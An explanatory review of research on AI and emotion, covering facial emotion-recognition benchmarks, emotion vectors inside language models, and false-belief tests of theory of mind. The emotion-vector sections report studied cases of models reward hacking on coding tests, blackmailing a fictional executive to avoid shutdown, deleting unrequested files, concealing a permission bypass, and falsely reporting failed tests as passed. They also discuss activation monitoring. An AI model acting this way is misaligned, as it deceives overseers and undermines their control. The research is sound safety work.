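The ban was still in force in October 2026, when *IA et émotions au travail* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) compared it with a Californian bill due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with a penalty of $500 per violation. The bill, AB 1883, would bar employers from using AI to read or infer workers' emotional states, according to *California targets AI emotion recognition in the workplace* (Rosanes, 2026).

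### Perceived emotion as the target

Some recent researchers predict only what an observer would see in a face, which avoids the unsupported step of inferring what the person feels. *EmoNet-Face* (2025) presents 2,500 computer-generated portraits. Four psychology experts rated each one for 40 emotions on a scale from 0 (absent) to 7 (most intense), so the same face can be rated as both relieved and proud. Because the portraits don't show real people, the ratings can only describe how the faces look.

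The experts often disagreed. For one portrait, their ratings of relief were 7, 0, 0 and 3. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 for identical ratings and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement between two experts averaged 0.20 across all 40 emotions and 0.47 across the five they agreed on most, which included anger and amusement. A dataset with a single label per picture would have hidden this disagreement.

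The original benchmark study concluded that general-purpose models that process images and text were on average hardly better than guessing. But one of its prompts required each model to name exactly 25 emotions per face. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 on the five emotions with that prompt and 0.43 with a prompt that set no number. Hallmen and colleagues then asked eleven other models a separate question about each emotion ("Does this face express anger?") and used the probability each model gave to "yes". The models averaged 0.55 on the same five emotions. Every one agreed with an individual expert better than a second expert did, but only one beat the combined judgement of three experts. Current models can therefore judge how some emotions look about as well as people can, at least in generated portraits.

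Observers can also see one emotion in a face and feel another. For the dataset in *Advancing Face-to-Face Emotion Communication*, 73 people read a short scenario before each clip of an actor, then rated separately the emotion the clip expressed and the emotion they felt. *Modelling the Interplay of Eye-Tracking Temporal Dynamics and Personality for Emotion Detection* (2025) reports that a model predicted the perceived emotion more easily than the felt one. Giving the model the emotion the actor meant to portray helped a great deal, whereas eye-tracking data helped more with predicting what viewers felt.

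The written scenarios matter because people use context when they judge a face. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, people rated photographs of actors with and without the scenario each actor was portraying, and their judgements changed with the context. Context can also change how reliably a scowl indicates anger. Suppose 60 percent of people who have just been insulted are angry. If people scowl at the same rates as before, 35 percent of the time when angry and 5 percent otherwise, 1,000 insulted people would produce 210 angry scowls and 20 others, so a scowl would indicate anger 91 percent of the time. But an observer who knew about the insult and never saw the face could guess anger and be right 60 percent of the time.

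## Does a language model have emotions in any functional sense?

Face-reading software is meant to detect emotion in people, but researchers have also started to look for emotion in chatbots themselves. They began by checking whether emotional language changes a chatbot's answers and by asking the chatbot how it feels.

### Emotional prompts and anxiety questionnaires

In 2023 Li and colleagues published EmotionPrompt, a method that adds an emotional sentence, such as "This is very important to my career", to an ordinary request. They reported that such sentences often improved a model's answers. In 2025 Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard questionnaire about how anxious a person feels at the moment. The model's score rose after it had processed accounts of traumatic events, and relaxation exercises brought it partway back down.

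Text prediction can explain both results without an emotional state. In the text that models learn from, people who say that something matters to their career probably get more careful replies, and people who have just read about a car crash are more likely to call themselves tense. A model that is good at predicting text will reproduce both patterns. The questionnaire therefore measures how the model continues a conversation with frightening content. To interpret the score as anxiety, a researcher would also need to show that it predicts other things that go with anxiety in people, such as avoiding risks.

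Anthropic discusses the same problem in its April 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. A model's reports about itself may repeat phrases from its training data or follow the wording of the question. Anthropic asked the model 450 questions about its own circumstances and compared the emotions expressed in the answers with measurements of emotion concepts in its internal activity. The correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.46. Even at the highest correlation, the two measures share only 21 percent of their variation (0.46²), so the answers are a poor substitute for measuring the model's internal activity.

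### How to find an emotion concept inside a model

Those internal measurements use a method that Sofroniew and colleagues developed on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the study that found the "blissful" pattern. They started with 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence, for a total of 205,200 stories. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion in other ways. In one story about desperation, a man who cannot pay his rent checks his bank account every hour.

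The team then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity, a long list of numbers for each word or word fragment. They skipped the first 49 words or fragments of every story because the emotion might not be clear yet. For each emotion, they averaged the remaining lists and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result is an activation vector, a direction in the model's activity associated with that emotion.

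Such a vector can also reflect things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the team recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral conversations and found the main directions in which that activity varied, taking enough of them to account for half of the variation. They then removed those directions from every emotion vector.

Suppose the activity were just two numbers. Desperate stories average (5, 3) and all stories average (4, 1), so the difference is (1, 2). If neutral conversations differ from each other mainly in the first number, perhaps because it reflects how formal the text is, the team would remove that direction and keep (0, 2). A new text then counts as more "desperate" the higher its second number is.

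The vectors also worked on text that wasn't used to make them. A message from someone who had lost their job and received an eviction notice activated "desperate", although the message didn't contain that word. In another test, a user said they had taken a certain dose of Tylenol for back pain. As the number of milligrams rose from safe to dangerous, "afraid" became more active and "calm" less so. Only the number changed, so the vectors cannot simply be responding to emotional words.

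### Do other models have the same vectors?

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). The direction along which Claude's 171 emotion vectors differed most correlated 0.81 with people's ratings of valence, and the direction with the next-largest differences correlated 0.66 with arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, because the meanings of the emotion words alone might produce a similar arrangement.

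*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated this part of the study on Gemma 2 27B, a model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested two smaller models.

| Model | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
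| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |

The figures for the two smaller models are the best from any layer, so they are slightly inflated. Arousal was also less stable than valence. Hollowell does not count the arousal result as replicated, because the correlation held only with the full set of emotions and in late layers. In the two smaller models, the correlation depended on which model had written the stories, and with stories by Apertus it never exceeded 0.21.

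In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) also tried steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activity while it runs. Steering changed the emotional tone of the text in all nine models, the smallest of which is thousands of times smaller than the largest current systems. A separate emotion classifier detected the expected change in 37 of 40 cases. But vectors for opposite emotions never pointed in opposite directions. In one model, the vectors for "happy" and "sad" had a cosine similarity of 0.32, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite.

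A difference in method could explain much of this apparent failure to replicate Claude's results. Jeong subtracted the average for neutral text, while Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average across emotions. Suppose happy stories average (3, 1), sad stories (3, −1) and neutral text (0, 0). Subtracting the neutral average leaves (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a similarity of 0.8 because they share a large first number. Subtracting the average of the two emotions, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. Some of the opposition between Claude's emotion vectors therefore comes from how the researchers calculated them.

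### What happens when researchers change the vectors

A vector can match an emotion concept without affecting anything the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues tested for effects with 64 activities. They had the model choose one activity from every possible pair and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher, while those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.74.

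The team then steered the model with one vector at a time while it processed the descriptions of half the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had been choosing equally between two activities, a 212-point gain for one would lead it to choose that activity 77 percent of the time, and a 303-point loss would reduce that to 15 percent. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated 0.85 with how strongly each vector had correlated with preference beforehand.

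These results show that the vectors affect the model's choices, but not that the model was in a blissful state when it chose. The researchers added the vector only at the words describing an activity, which may have worked much like rewriting "format data into tables" as "blissfully format data into tables".

Experiments on longer tasks are harder to explain in this way, because the steering ran through the whole task. In some tasks, the model had to write code that passed tests no honest solution could pass. Steering towards "desperate" made it cheat more often, for example with code that worked only for the kind of numbers in the tests, and steering towards "calm" made it cheat less. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking. The two vectors had the same effects on how often the model blackmailed an executive at a fictional company to avoid being shut down or restricted. That experiment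 used an early version of the model, because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made the model more likely to agree with users' false claims, while steering away from these emotions made it harsher.

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model has "functional emotions". They define these as patterns of expression and behaviour "modeled after humans under the influence of an emotion" and caused by the model's internal representations of emotion concepts. This definition does not depend on whether the model feels anything. They also list differences from human emotion, including that a model has no heartbeat or hormones and uses the same emotion vectors for the user, the assistant and any character in a story.

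The vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is about to write, rather than a lasting mood. The team tried to train a detector for a speaker's underlying emotion, including emotions the speaker hides. The detector did fairly well on conversations like its training data, but on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content. If the model keeps track of a character's mood, it may do so by using attention to look up earlier parts of the conversation when it needs them.

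### Emotion, or knowledge about emotion?

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) ask whether the vectors do what emotions do, without requiring a feeling or a body. In their account, an emotion involves interpreting a situation, for instance as threatening or beyond one's control, and then reorganising how one processes information. A frightened person's attention narrows to the threat, decisions about it speed up, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross think Claude does something like the interpreting but not the reorganising, and that its vectors influence its output as any other information in a conversation would.

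They also object that the vectors are too consistent. Brain-imaging studies have not found a fixed pattern of activity for each emotion, just as studies of faces have not found a fixed expression. They therefore think a single stable vector for fear looks more like knowledge of what "fear" means than like fear itself.

The second objection is weaker than it seems, because each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, and averaging produces one vector however much the stories differ. To find out whether fear takes different forms in the model, researchers would have to measure how much the model's activity varies from one frightening story to the next.

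Hollowell's results better support the idea that the vectors contain knowledge. A model starts with a fixed list of numbers for each word, before it takes any context into account. In Gemma, these lists alone produced a correlation of 0.48 with valence. Most of the arrangement also exists in a model with no assistant training, which supports the same idea.

A novelist who knows what desperation is can write a desperate character without feeling desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author and the assistant to its character. But knowledge can also control behaviour. When the character cheats on a coding task, the user receives real code that does not work. If the model's knowledge of desperation helps determine what the assistant does next, that knowledge has one of the functions of an emotion, even if it lacks the others. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026)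 similarly accepts a "limited but genuine" emotional organisation in language models but denies that it amounts to an emotional character.

The claim about reorganisation is harder to assess, because Sofroniew and colleagues did not measure most of what Goldenberg and Gross mean by it. A language model uses the same layers for every word, but its attention weights change with the text. An experimenter could steer a model towards "afraid" and check whether the attention weights concentrate on threatening words.

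Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview provide some evidence that steering with emotion-related vectors can affect a model's decisions. The researchers took real coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. They cut each session off just before that point and let the model continue under steering. When they added a "frustration" or "paranoia" vector, the model more often stopped to reason first and did less damage. Adding "peaceful" or "relaxed" had the opposite effect. These vectors changed whether the model deliberated before acting, which is closer to what Goldenberg and Gross ask for than a change of tone.

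Such experiments can't show whether the effect would last, because the researchers add the vector again at every word. Sofroniew and colleagues have a little evidence on this from unsteered text. In their example, a user says that their marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good", then describes an anniversary party in identical words. In late layers, the "happy" vector was still less active during the party description when the marriage had been hard. However, the model could still refer to the earlier sentence. A stricter test would be to steer the model for a while, stop, replace the text it wrote while steered with neutral text, and see whether any effect remained.

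### Emotion, or the situation behind it?

Desperate people in stories are usually running out of options. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the "desperate" vector may track this situation rather than the emotion. The model would then represent features such as how constrained it is, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. Because people describe such situations in emotional language, a vector built from emotional stories would pick up some of these features. Steering with it would work when the emotion and the situation occur together, and fail when they don't.

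Vectors absorb other features of the material researchers build them from. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that an "anger" vector made from pictures of faces promoted words for a suit and family members.

Peiris bases the argument mainly on the Mythos Preview system card. It is hard to explain in terms of emotions why "peaceful" leads to destructive actions when "desperate" leads to cheating. Trait vectors such as "perfectionist", which do not represent emotions, had the same effect as "paranoia". Peiris suggests that both put the model in a situation that calls for care. In another episode, the model tried to prove something unprovable. "Desperate" rose during its honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial trick, and "hopeful" and "satisfied" were active as it presented an incorrect proof.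 Peiris reads this as a change of situation, from having no way forward to having one.

Some of this evidence is weak. People are often satisfied with wrong answers, because satisfaction depends on what they believe they have achieved. Emotion researchers also don't expect all unpleasant emotions to have the same effects, and in the original study, steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Peiris replies that if researchers can assign every result its own emotion, the theory becomes hard to refute. That is true, but they can also describe almost any episode as a situation after the fact.

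Peiris also argues from the original data that if desperation had caused the model to cheat in a coding task, its text should have looked desperate. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model towards "desperate", it cheated without any sign of desperation in its text, whereas steering it away from "calm" produced capital letters and outbursts. In the blackmail experiment, though, the same "desperate" vector made the model's reasoning more and more frantic. The composed tone in the coding task may therefore have more to do with how people usually write about code.

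Peiris also proposes measuring the emotion vectors during episodes, described in the system card, in which the model concealed what it was doing. In one, the model got around a permission limit with code that then erased itself. Anthropic studied these episodes with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activity into many separate features without starting from a list of emotions. Anthropic found active features for concealment and for avoiding suspicion, but the card includes no emotion readings for those episodes. If the emotion vectors stay flat while the concealment features are active, the vectors fail to detect something important.

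The test would show whether emotion vectors are enough for monitoring a model. It would be weaker evidence about what the "desperate" vector represents, because the vector could represent desperation in the coding tasks even if no emotion is involved in concealment. Peiris's second suggestion is more relevant to that question. Researchers would apply the autoencoder to the coding tasks and see whether features related to cheating become active before the "desperate" vector's activation rises.

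The system card reports that a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was closest to the vectors for "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", with a cosine similarity of only 0.13. The feature has an unpleasant connotation, but it points in a largely different direction from any of these emotions.

### A vector for tasks that go badly

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from open models. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) had models write 1,774 short narratives about everyday tasks going well or badly. They told the models not to use emotional words, and no story involved cheating. They then computed a vector from the difference in model activity between the two kinds of story, which they call task badness.

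They first checked that the vector responds to failure, not just to large numbers. The model read that its fix had failed the tests for the Nth time and that the run had taken M seconds. Task badness rose with N, levelling off at around ten failures, but did not rise comparably with M. In Qwen3.6-27B, the vector mostly promoted words about trying and being unable, while a "desperation" vector promoted words like "panic" and "helpless".

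On impossible coding tasks, task badness in Qwen climbed over the ten turns before the model cheated, then fell almost to its level on tasks the model could solve. On one task, Qwen cheated 97 percent of the time. Subtracting a moderate amount of task badness reduced that rate to 39 percent, a larger drop than subtracting desperation produced. The model still recognised that the tests were impossible to pass, but kept trying honest fixes for longer. Subtracting twice as much ended the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model instead repeatedly reported that failed tests had passed.

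This supports Peiris, since a vector built from situations worked better than one built from an emotion. But when the team split task badness into parts, the part related to mood reduced cheating the most. The team had kept emotional words out of the stories, but readers can still infer something about how a person feels from a story about their task going badly. The pattern also varied between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, task badness was high in runs that failed, whether or not the model cheated.

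The two explanations may be impossible to separate completely. Goldenberg and Gross describe the first step of an emotion as judging a situation, including whether one can control it. Being out of options is part of what makes a person desperate. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) similarly describes the "desperate" vector as encoding that a situation is urgent and that the current approach is failing.

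### What did the emotion words predict?

The names of the 171 vectors gave Sofroniew and colleagues guesses to test. If they had numbered the vectors instead, as McDermott might have advised, they would have had no reason to try one before another on the coding tasks. The table compares some natural guesses with the results. The last row is from Mythos Preview and the others are from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

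| Steering | Natural guess | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Towards "desperate" | More cheating | More cheating |
| Towards "calm" | Less cheating | Less cheating |
| Towards "angry" | More blackmail | More at low strength, then less |
| Away from "nervous" | Less blackmail, or fewer scruples | More blackmail |
| Towards "sad" | No clear guess | Less blackmail |
| Towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" | Fewer destructive actions | More destructive actions |

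The first two guesses, about the effects that matter most for the study's conclusion, were right. The result for anger also makes sense in human terms. At high strength, the model revealed the executive's affair to the whole company, losing the secret it could have used for blackmail. Anthropic called the result in the last row "somewhat unexpected" and compared it to the way people in a bad mood tend to brood instead of acting. That explanation is plausible, but Anthropic offered it after seeing the result.

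The vectors' names were also a poorer guide to preferences in the newer model. According to Peiris, the Mythos Preview card reported that models' task preferences correlated more consistently with arousal than with valence. Anthropic took this to mean that the vectors were tracking engagement more than pleasure, which fits poorly with the earlier result for "blissful".

An emotion word was therefore a more useful label than a serial number, but it is less clear that it was more useful than a plain description of the situation. "Running out of options" would also have led researchers to expect more cheating. To compare the two labels, researchers could test whether the effect continues after the situation has ended, as when people who are angry about a traffic jam snap at a colleague who had nothing to do with it. If a model that had just failed at one task behaved worse on an unrelated one,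 with the record of the failure removed, only the emotional description would have predicted it. The evidence that the vectors are local makes such a carry-over unlikely.

For monitoring, the choice of name may matter less than the error rate. In their summary of the study, Sofroniew and colleagues suggest watching for spikes in vectors such as "desperate" as an early warning of bad behaviour. That could be difficult. In Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues' data, 73 percent of the Qwen runs that never cheated reached the level of task badness at which other runs cheated, so an alarm set at that level would have gone off in about 35 of 48 honest runs. The rise within a run was more informative. Given one run that cheated and one that did not, comparing their rises would identify the cheating run 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

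## Do false-belief tests show theory of mind in language models?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, and to use this to predict what they will do. A program that learns from text might well acquire this ability, because stories often include characters with false beliefs. Psychologists already had a standard test for it, the false-belief test, which takes only a few sentences to describe, so researchers could give it to language models almost unchanged.

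### From chimpanzees to children

David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term "theory of mind" in a 1978 paper that asked whether chimpanzees have one. They showed a chimpanzee films of a person with a problem, such as food out of reach, and let her choose between photographs, one of which showed a solution. She usually chose that one. She may have understood what the person wanted, but she may also just have known how to get the food. Commentators, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, suggested testing with a person who has a false belief instead, because when people's beliefs are true, anyone who knows the facts can predict their behaviour without thinking about their beliefs.

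Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published a false-belief test for children in 1983. In the best-known version, from 1985, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the marble is there. Children who answer from their own knowledge say the box. Most three-year-olds get this wrong, and most children get it right within a few years.

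When a child passes a false-belief test, psychologists take it as evidence that the child can attribute a belief to someone while knowing that it is untrue. This is reasonable for a child who has probably never heard the puzzle and has to set aside what they know. A failure is harder to interpret, because a young child may lose track of the story, and younger children have shown some ability on easier versions. Adults also have trouble setting aside what they know. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2007 experiment by Birch and Bloom in which adults who knew an object's location overestimated the chance that a mistaken character would look there.

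*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) presented ToMnet, the grid-world network that passed a false-belief test. ToMnet learned from watching agents that moved at random, followed fixed rules or had been trained with rewards. This taught it how agents generally behave, so it could predict what a new one would do after a few observations. Since its designers had trained it to predict other agents, its success was less surprising than a pass by a language model would be.

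### The first language models to take the test

Early language models did badly on false-belief tests. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 on computer-generated stories in which someone moves an object, sometimes while another character is away. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 percent. GPT-3 scored at most 60 percent on questions about what a character thought, but 90 to 100 percent on questions about where the object was. It often answered the questions about beliefs with the object's latest location, as a three-year-old would. Sap and colleagues attributed this to language models' known tendency to favour whatever the text mentioned most recently.

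A few months later, Kosinski's *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023) reported much better results for newer models. GPT-3.5, from November 2022, solved 90 percent of 40 false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved 95 percent. Kosinski argued that we should either credit the models with theory of mind or doubt that these tests measure it in people.

### One bag, five stories

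In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed a few words in some of Kosinski's stories. In one story, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, so after reading the label, she should believe that the bag contains chocolate.

A model could get this right by working out what Sam knows, or by following a simple rule that people in such stories believe the label. The table compares that rule with the rule that people believe whatever is true, and shows how GPT-3.5 completed the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of".

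| Version of the story | What Sam should believe | "People believe the label" | "People believe the truth" | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam cannot see inside | Chocolate | Chocolate | Popcorn | Chocolate (99%) |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate | Popcorn | Chocolate (95%) |
| Sam cannot read | Nothing in particular | Chocolate | Popcorn | Chocolate (98%) |
| A friend has told Sam to ignore the label | Popcorn | Chocolate | Popcorn | Chocolate (97%) |
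| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | Popcorn | Chocolate | Popcorn | Chocolate (87%) |

Passing one version of the test isn't enough to show that a model tracks beliefs. A model that assumes people believe the label would answer "chocolate" to both versions, which is correct for the original story but wrong for the transparent bag. A model that assumes people believe the truth would answer "popcorn" to both and fail only the original. To rule out both assumptions, a model has to answer "chocolate" to the original and "popcorn" to the transparent bag. GPT-3.5 answered "chocolate" every time, as a model that assumes people believe the label would.

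The version with the friend requires the model to judge Sam's sources of information. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) explains that Sam at first has only the label and no reason to distrust it, but a trusted friend is a more credible source. GPT-3.5 still based its answer on the label, even though the story stated that Sam believed her friend.

The result for the transparent bag depended on the wording of the question. When the sentence to complete was "She loves eating", GPT-3.5 favoured "popcorn" over "chocolate" by 58 to 36 percent. Ullman had at first reported a failure on this wording too, but then found that an accidental double space in the story had made "chocolate" more likely. An answer that changes with an extra space is unreliable in the psychologist's sense, which weakens the evidence from successes as well as failures.

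### Kosinski's controls

Kosinski revised the tasks after reviewers asked for changes. In the new version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, each task has eight stories. One contains a false belief, and three nearly identical ones remove the reason for it. In the popcorn task, Sam looks inside the bag before reading the label in one of these three stories, the label is correct in another, and a cousin tells her what is in the bag in the third. The other four stories swap popcorn and chocolate. The story with the correct label also helps detect models that assume the main character is always wrong, because they would say Sam believes the bag contains chocolate even though nothing has told her so.

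A model had to answer two questions about each story, one about the facts and one about the character's belief, and failed the task if any of its 16 answers was wrong. The November 2022 model's score fell from 90 to 60 percent when Kosinski revised the stories, and to 20 percent with the controls. GPT-4's score fell only from 95 to 75 percent. In the popcorn task, Sam believed her cousin in 99.6 percent of GPT-4's completions. *PNAS* published the paper in 2024 with the same final scores.

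The 75 percent score matches the average for six-year-olds in an analysis of 178 studies, but the comparison is rough because those studies scored children less strictly. If a model answered each question correctly 98 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 questions right on 0.98¹⁶, or 72 percent, of the tasks. At 90 percent per question, it would solve only 19 percent. The older model could therefore have scored 20 percent while answering most questions correctly. Its errors were probably not independent, though, since the controls alone lowered its score by 40 points.

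Kosinski also reports that the 11 models' scores on tasks with a mislabelled container correlated 0.98 with their scores on tasks where someone moves an object, and suggests that a single ability, such as detecting false beliefs, drives both. This is good convergent validity, but the models ranged from a small one released in 2018 to GPT-4, and larger, newer models were better at nearly everything. Scores on arithmetic or translation might have correlated almost as strongly. Without such a comparison, we can't tell from the correlation whether the shared ability is theory of mind or general ability with language.

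The controls and Kosinski's use of newly written stories make it less likely that GPT-4 succeeded by following a simple rule or remembering familiar puzzles. Kosinski accepts that rules and memory probably explain some of the answers. Pang, Pang and colleagues asked for tests of other explanations, such as associative learning, in their 2025 letter to *PNAS*, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* Researchers who study animals have long tested such alternatives, and they build their case gradually from several kinds of experiment.

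### What does a failure show?

Ullman thinks a few failures can outweigh many successes. Suppose someone claims that a machine has learned to multiply, and the machine gets 100 questions such as 5 × 5 right but fails completely on 213 × 261. Reporting a 99 percent success rate would be a mistake, because the failure suggests that the machine memorised answers instead of learning a general method.

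Kosinski replies that Ullman altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures do not show how often a model succeeds. A model may also fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. For example, it might not understand transparency, just as a poor child might fail an intelligence test question because they have never heard of a regatta.

That objection is fair for the transparent bag, but not for all of Ullman's examples. A reader doesn't need to know about plastic to understand that Sam believes her friend, or that she remembers filling the bag herself. Kosinski's controls also used no transparent containers, yet they reduced GPT-3.5's score from 60 to 20 percent. GPT-3.5 probably relied heavily on the familiar story's pattern. GPT-4 did much better on the same controls in 2023, so Ullman's results are weak evidence about current models.

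Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, accept that altered stories can make a test harder in ways that have nothing to do with beliefs. A story may require knowledge of physics, for example, or contain more characters to keep track of. Added details can also mislead. If a story mentions that Sam cannot taste what is in the transparent bag, readers may assume the detail matters and conclude that she has to rely on the label. Hu and colleagues recommend testing for such difficulties separately. With the transparent bag, an experimenter could first ask what Sam sees when she looks at it. If the model answers "popcorn" and then says she believes the bag contains chocolate, a misunderstanding of transparency is no longer a good explanation for the error.

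Experimenters also need to test people on the altered stories, because critics had assumed that people would find them trivial. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave the stories to 757 people, who failed half of them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did poorly, and Hu and colleagues report that they did significantly worse than people. Occasionally failing such a story therefore cannot show that someone lacks theory of mind, but the gap between people and models still needed explaining.

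Researchers later wrote programs to search for difficult stories. Sclar and colleagues reported in 2025 that accuracy on such stories fell to 9 percent for GPT-4o and 0 percent for Llama-3.1-70B, both models from 2024. Because the search looked for stories that models got wrong, these figures show that hard cases exist but don't measure how often users would meet them.

### A test that a bias can pass

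For their main comparison, Strachan and colleagues gave five tests to 250 people and to three models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B. Each model took each test 15 times in separate conversations. People and all three models got nearly everything right on the ordinary false-belief stories, including new ones written for the study. The standard test had therefore stopped distinguishing between models by 2023.

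On the faux pas test, GPT-4 scored well below people, while LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on most of the other tests, scored better than people. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa says they are horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The test-taker must say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no.

Only two of 349 answers from the two GPT models stated that the speaker knew. Most of the errors were answers that the story did not give enough information, which is strictly true. When Strachan and colleagues instead asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or did not know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time. They concluded that it could make the inference but was too cautious to commit to it.

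LLaMA2-70B's high score had a simpler explanation. The right answer in every story was that the speaker did not know, so a model that always assumed ignorance would get a perfect score. The researchers wrote new versions in which the speaker's remark implied knowledge or gave no hint either way. People and GPT-4 adjusted their answers to each version, but LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish remarks that implied knowledge from neutral ones.

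Strachan and colleagues discovered that the low score had masked an ability, and that the high score was due to a bias, only because they varied the question and the story, much as Ullman had done with the bag.

### Same answers, same computation?

Hu and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement comes from two different questions: whether a model draws the same conclusions as people about what someone believes, and whether it does so by the same kind of computation. Researchers who think models have theory of mind have mostly given evidence on the first question, while critics have used altered stories to argue about the second.

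They compare this with the mirror test. An animal passes if it looks in a mirror and then touches a mark on its own forehead, which suggests that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be a good one for children. Ullman makes the same point about Kosinski's dilemma, arguing that researchers can trust false-belief tests in children and distrust them in language models, because children receive far less language and probably work differently inside. Nobody has shown that the tests measure the same thing in both, a property psychologists call measurement invariance.

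Passing a false-belief test may not show the same ability in a language model as it does in a person. People find the test hard because they have to suppress what they know. Strachan and colleagues suggest that a language model may have no perspective of its own to suppress, which would make following a character's belief a different and easier task. Researchers could check this by comparing errors as well as scores. If a model also overestimated the chance that Sally would look in the box, as adults tend to in such situations, that would be some evidence of a similar process, although the model could have learned the bias from human writing.

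Companies can make the problem worse by training models on published failures. Hu and colleagues compare this to adding each missed multiplication problem to a table of answers, which raises the score without changing the method. They recommend testing models that anyone can download, because a company cannot quietly change these after a test appears. Researchers can also examine how these models work internally.

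### How models keep track of beliefs

Several teams have found signs of characters' beliefs in language models' internal activity. In 2023, Jamali and colleagues reported that this activity contained information about whether a character's belief was true or false. Researchers later changed the activity to test whether models use such information.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, borrowed a control from child psychology. In 1990, Deborah Zaitchik compared false beliefs with "false" photographs, such as a photograph of a room that goes out of date when someone moves the furniture. A child or a program might pass a false-belief test with a general ability to handle outdated records, without reasoning about minds.

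They wrote matching problems of three kinds:

- **Belief.** Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. The owner then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where will Alice go to find it?
- **Photograph.** Someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue before the owner moves it. Where does the photograph show it?
- **Code.** A Python program stores a list as *a* and makes a copy called *b*, then changes *a*. What does *b* contain?

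Each problem also had a version in which the record stays up to date, for instance because Alice sees the truck move or because *b* is a second name for *a* and changes with it.

The main tests used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model with 1,920 attention heads. The team took a head's output on one version of a problem and inserted it into the model's run on another version, as Wang and colleagues had done with GPT-2. One group of heads, in layers 29 to 35, mattered when a belief went out of date. A mostly separate group in later layers retrieved the answer. When both the state of the belief and the right answer changed, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects when each changed alone, with a correlation of 0.98 across all heads.

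Largely the same heads detected outdated beliefs, outdated photographs and outdated copies in code. The pattern of effects for beliefs correlated 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and 0.90 with the pattern for code. The team then steered the heads with directions taken from each kind of problem. On the belief stories, the photograph direction shifted the answer 111 percent as much as the belief direction did, and the code direction shifted it 75 percent as much. The belief direction transferred less well to code problems, where it had only 36 percent of the effect of the code direction.

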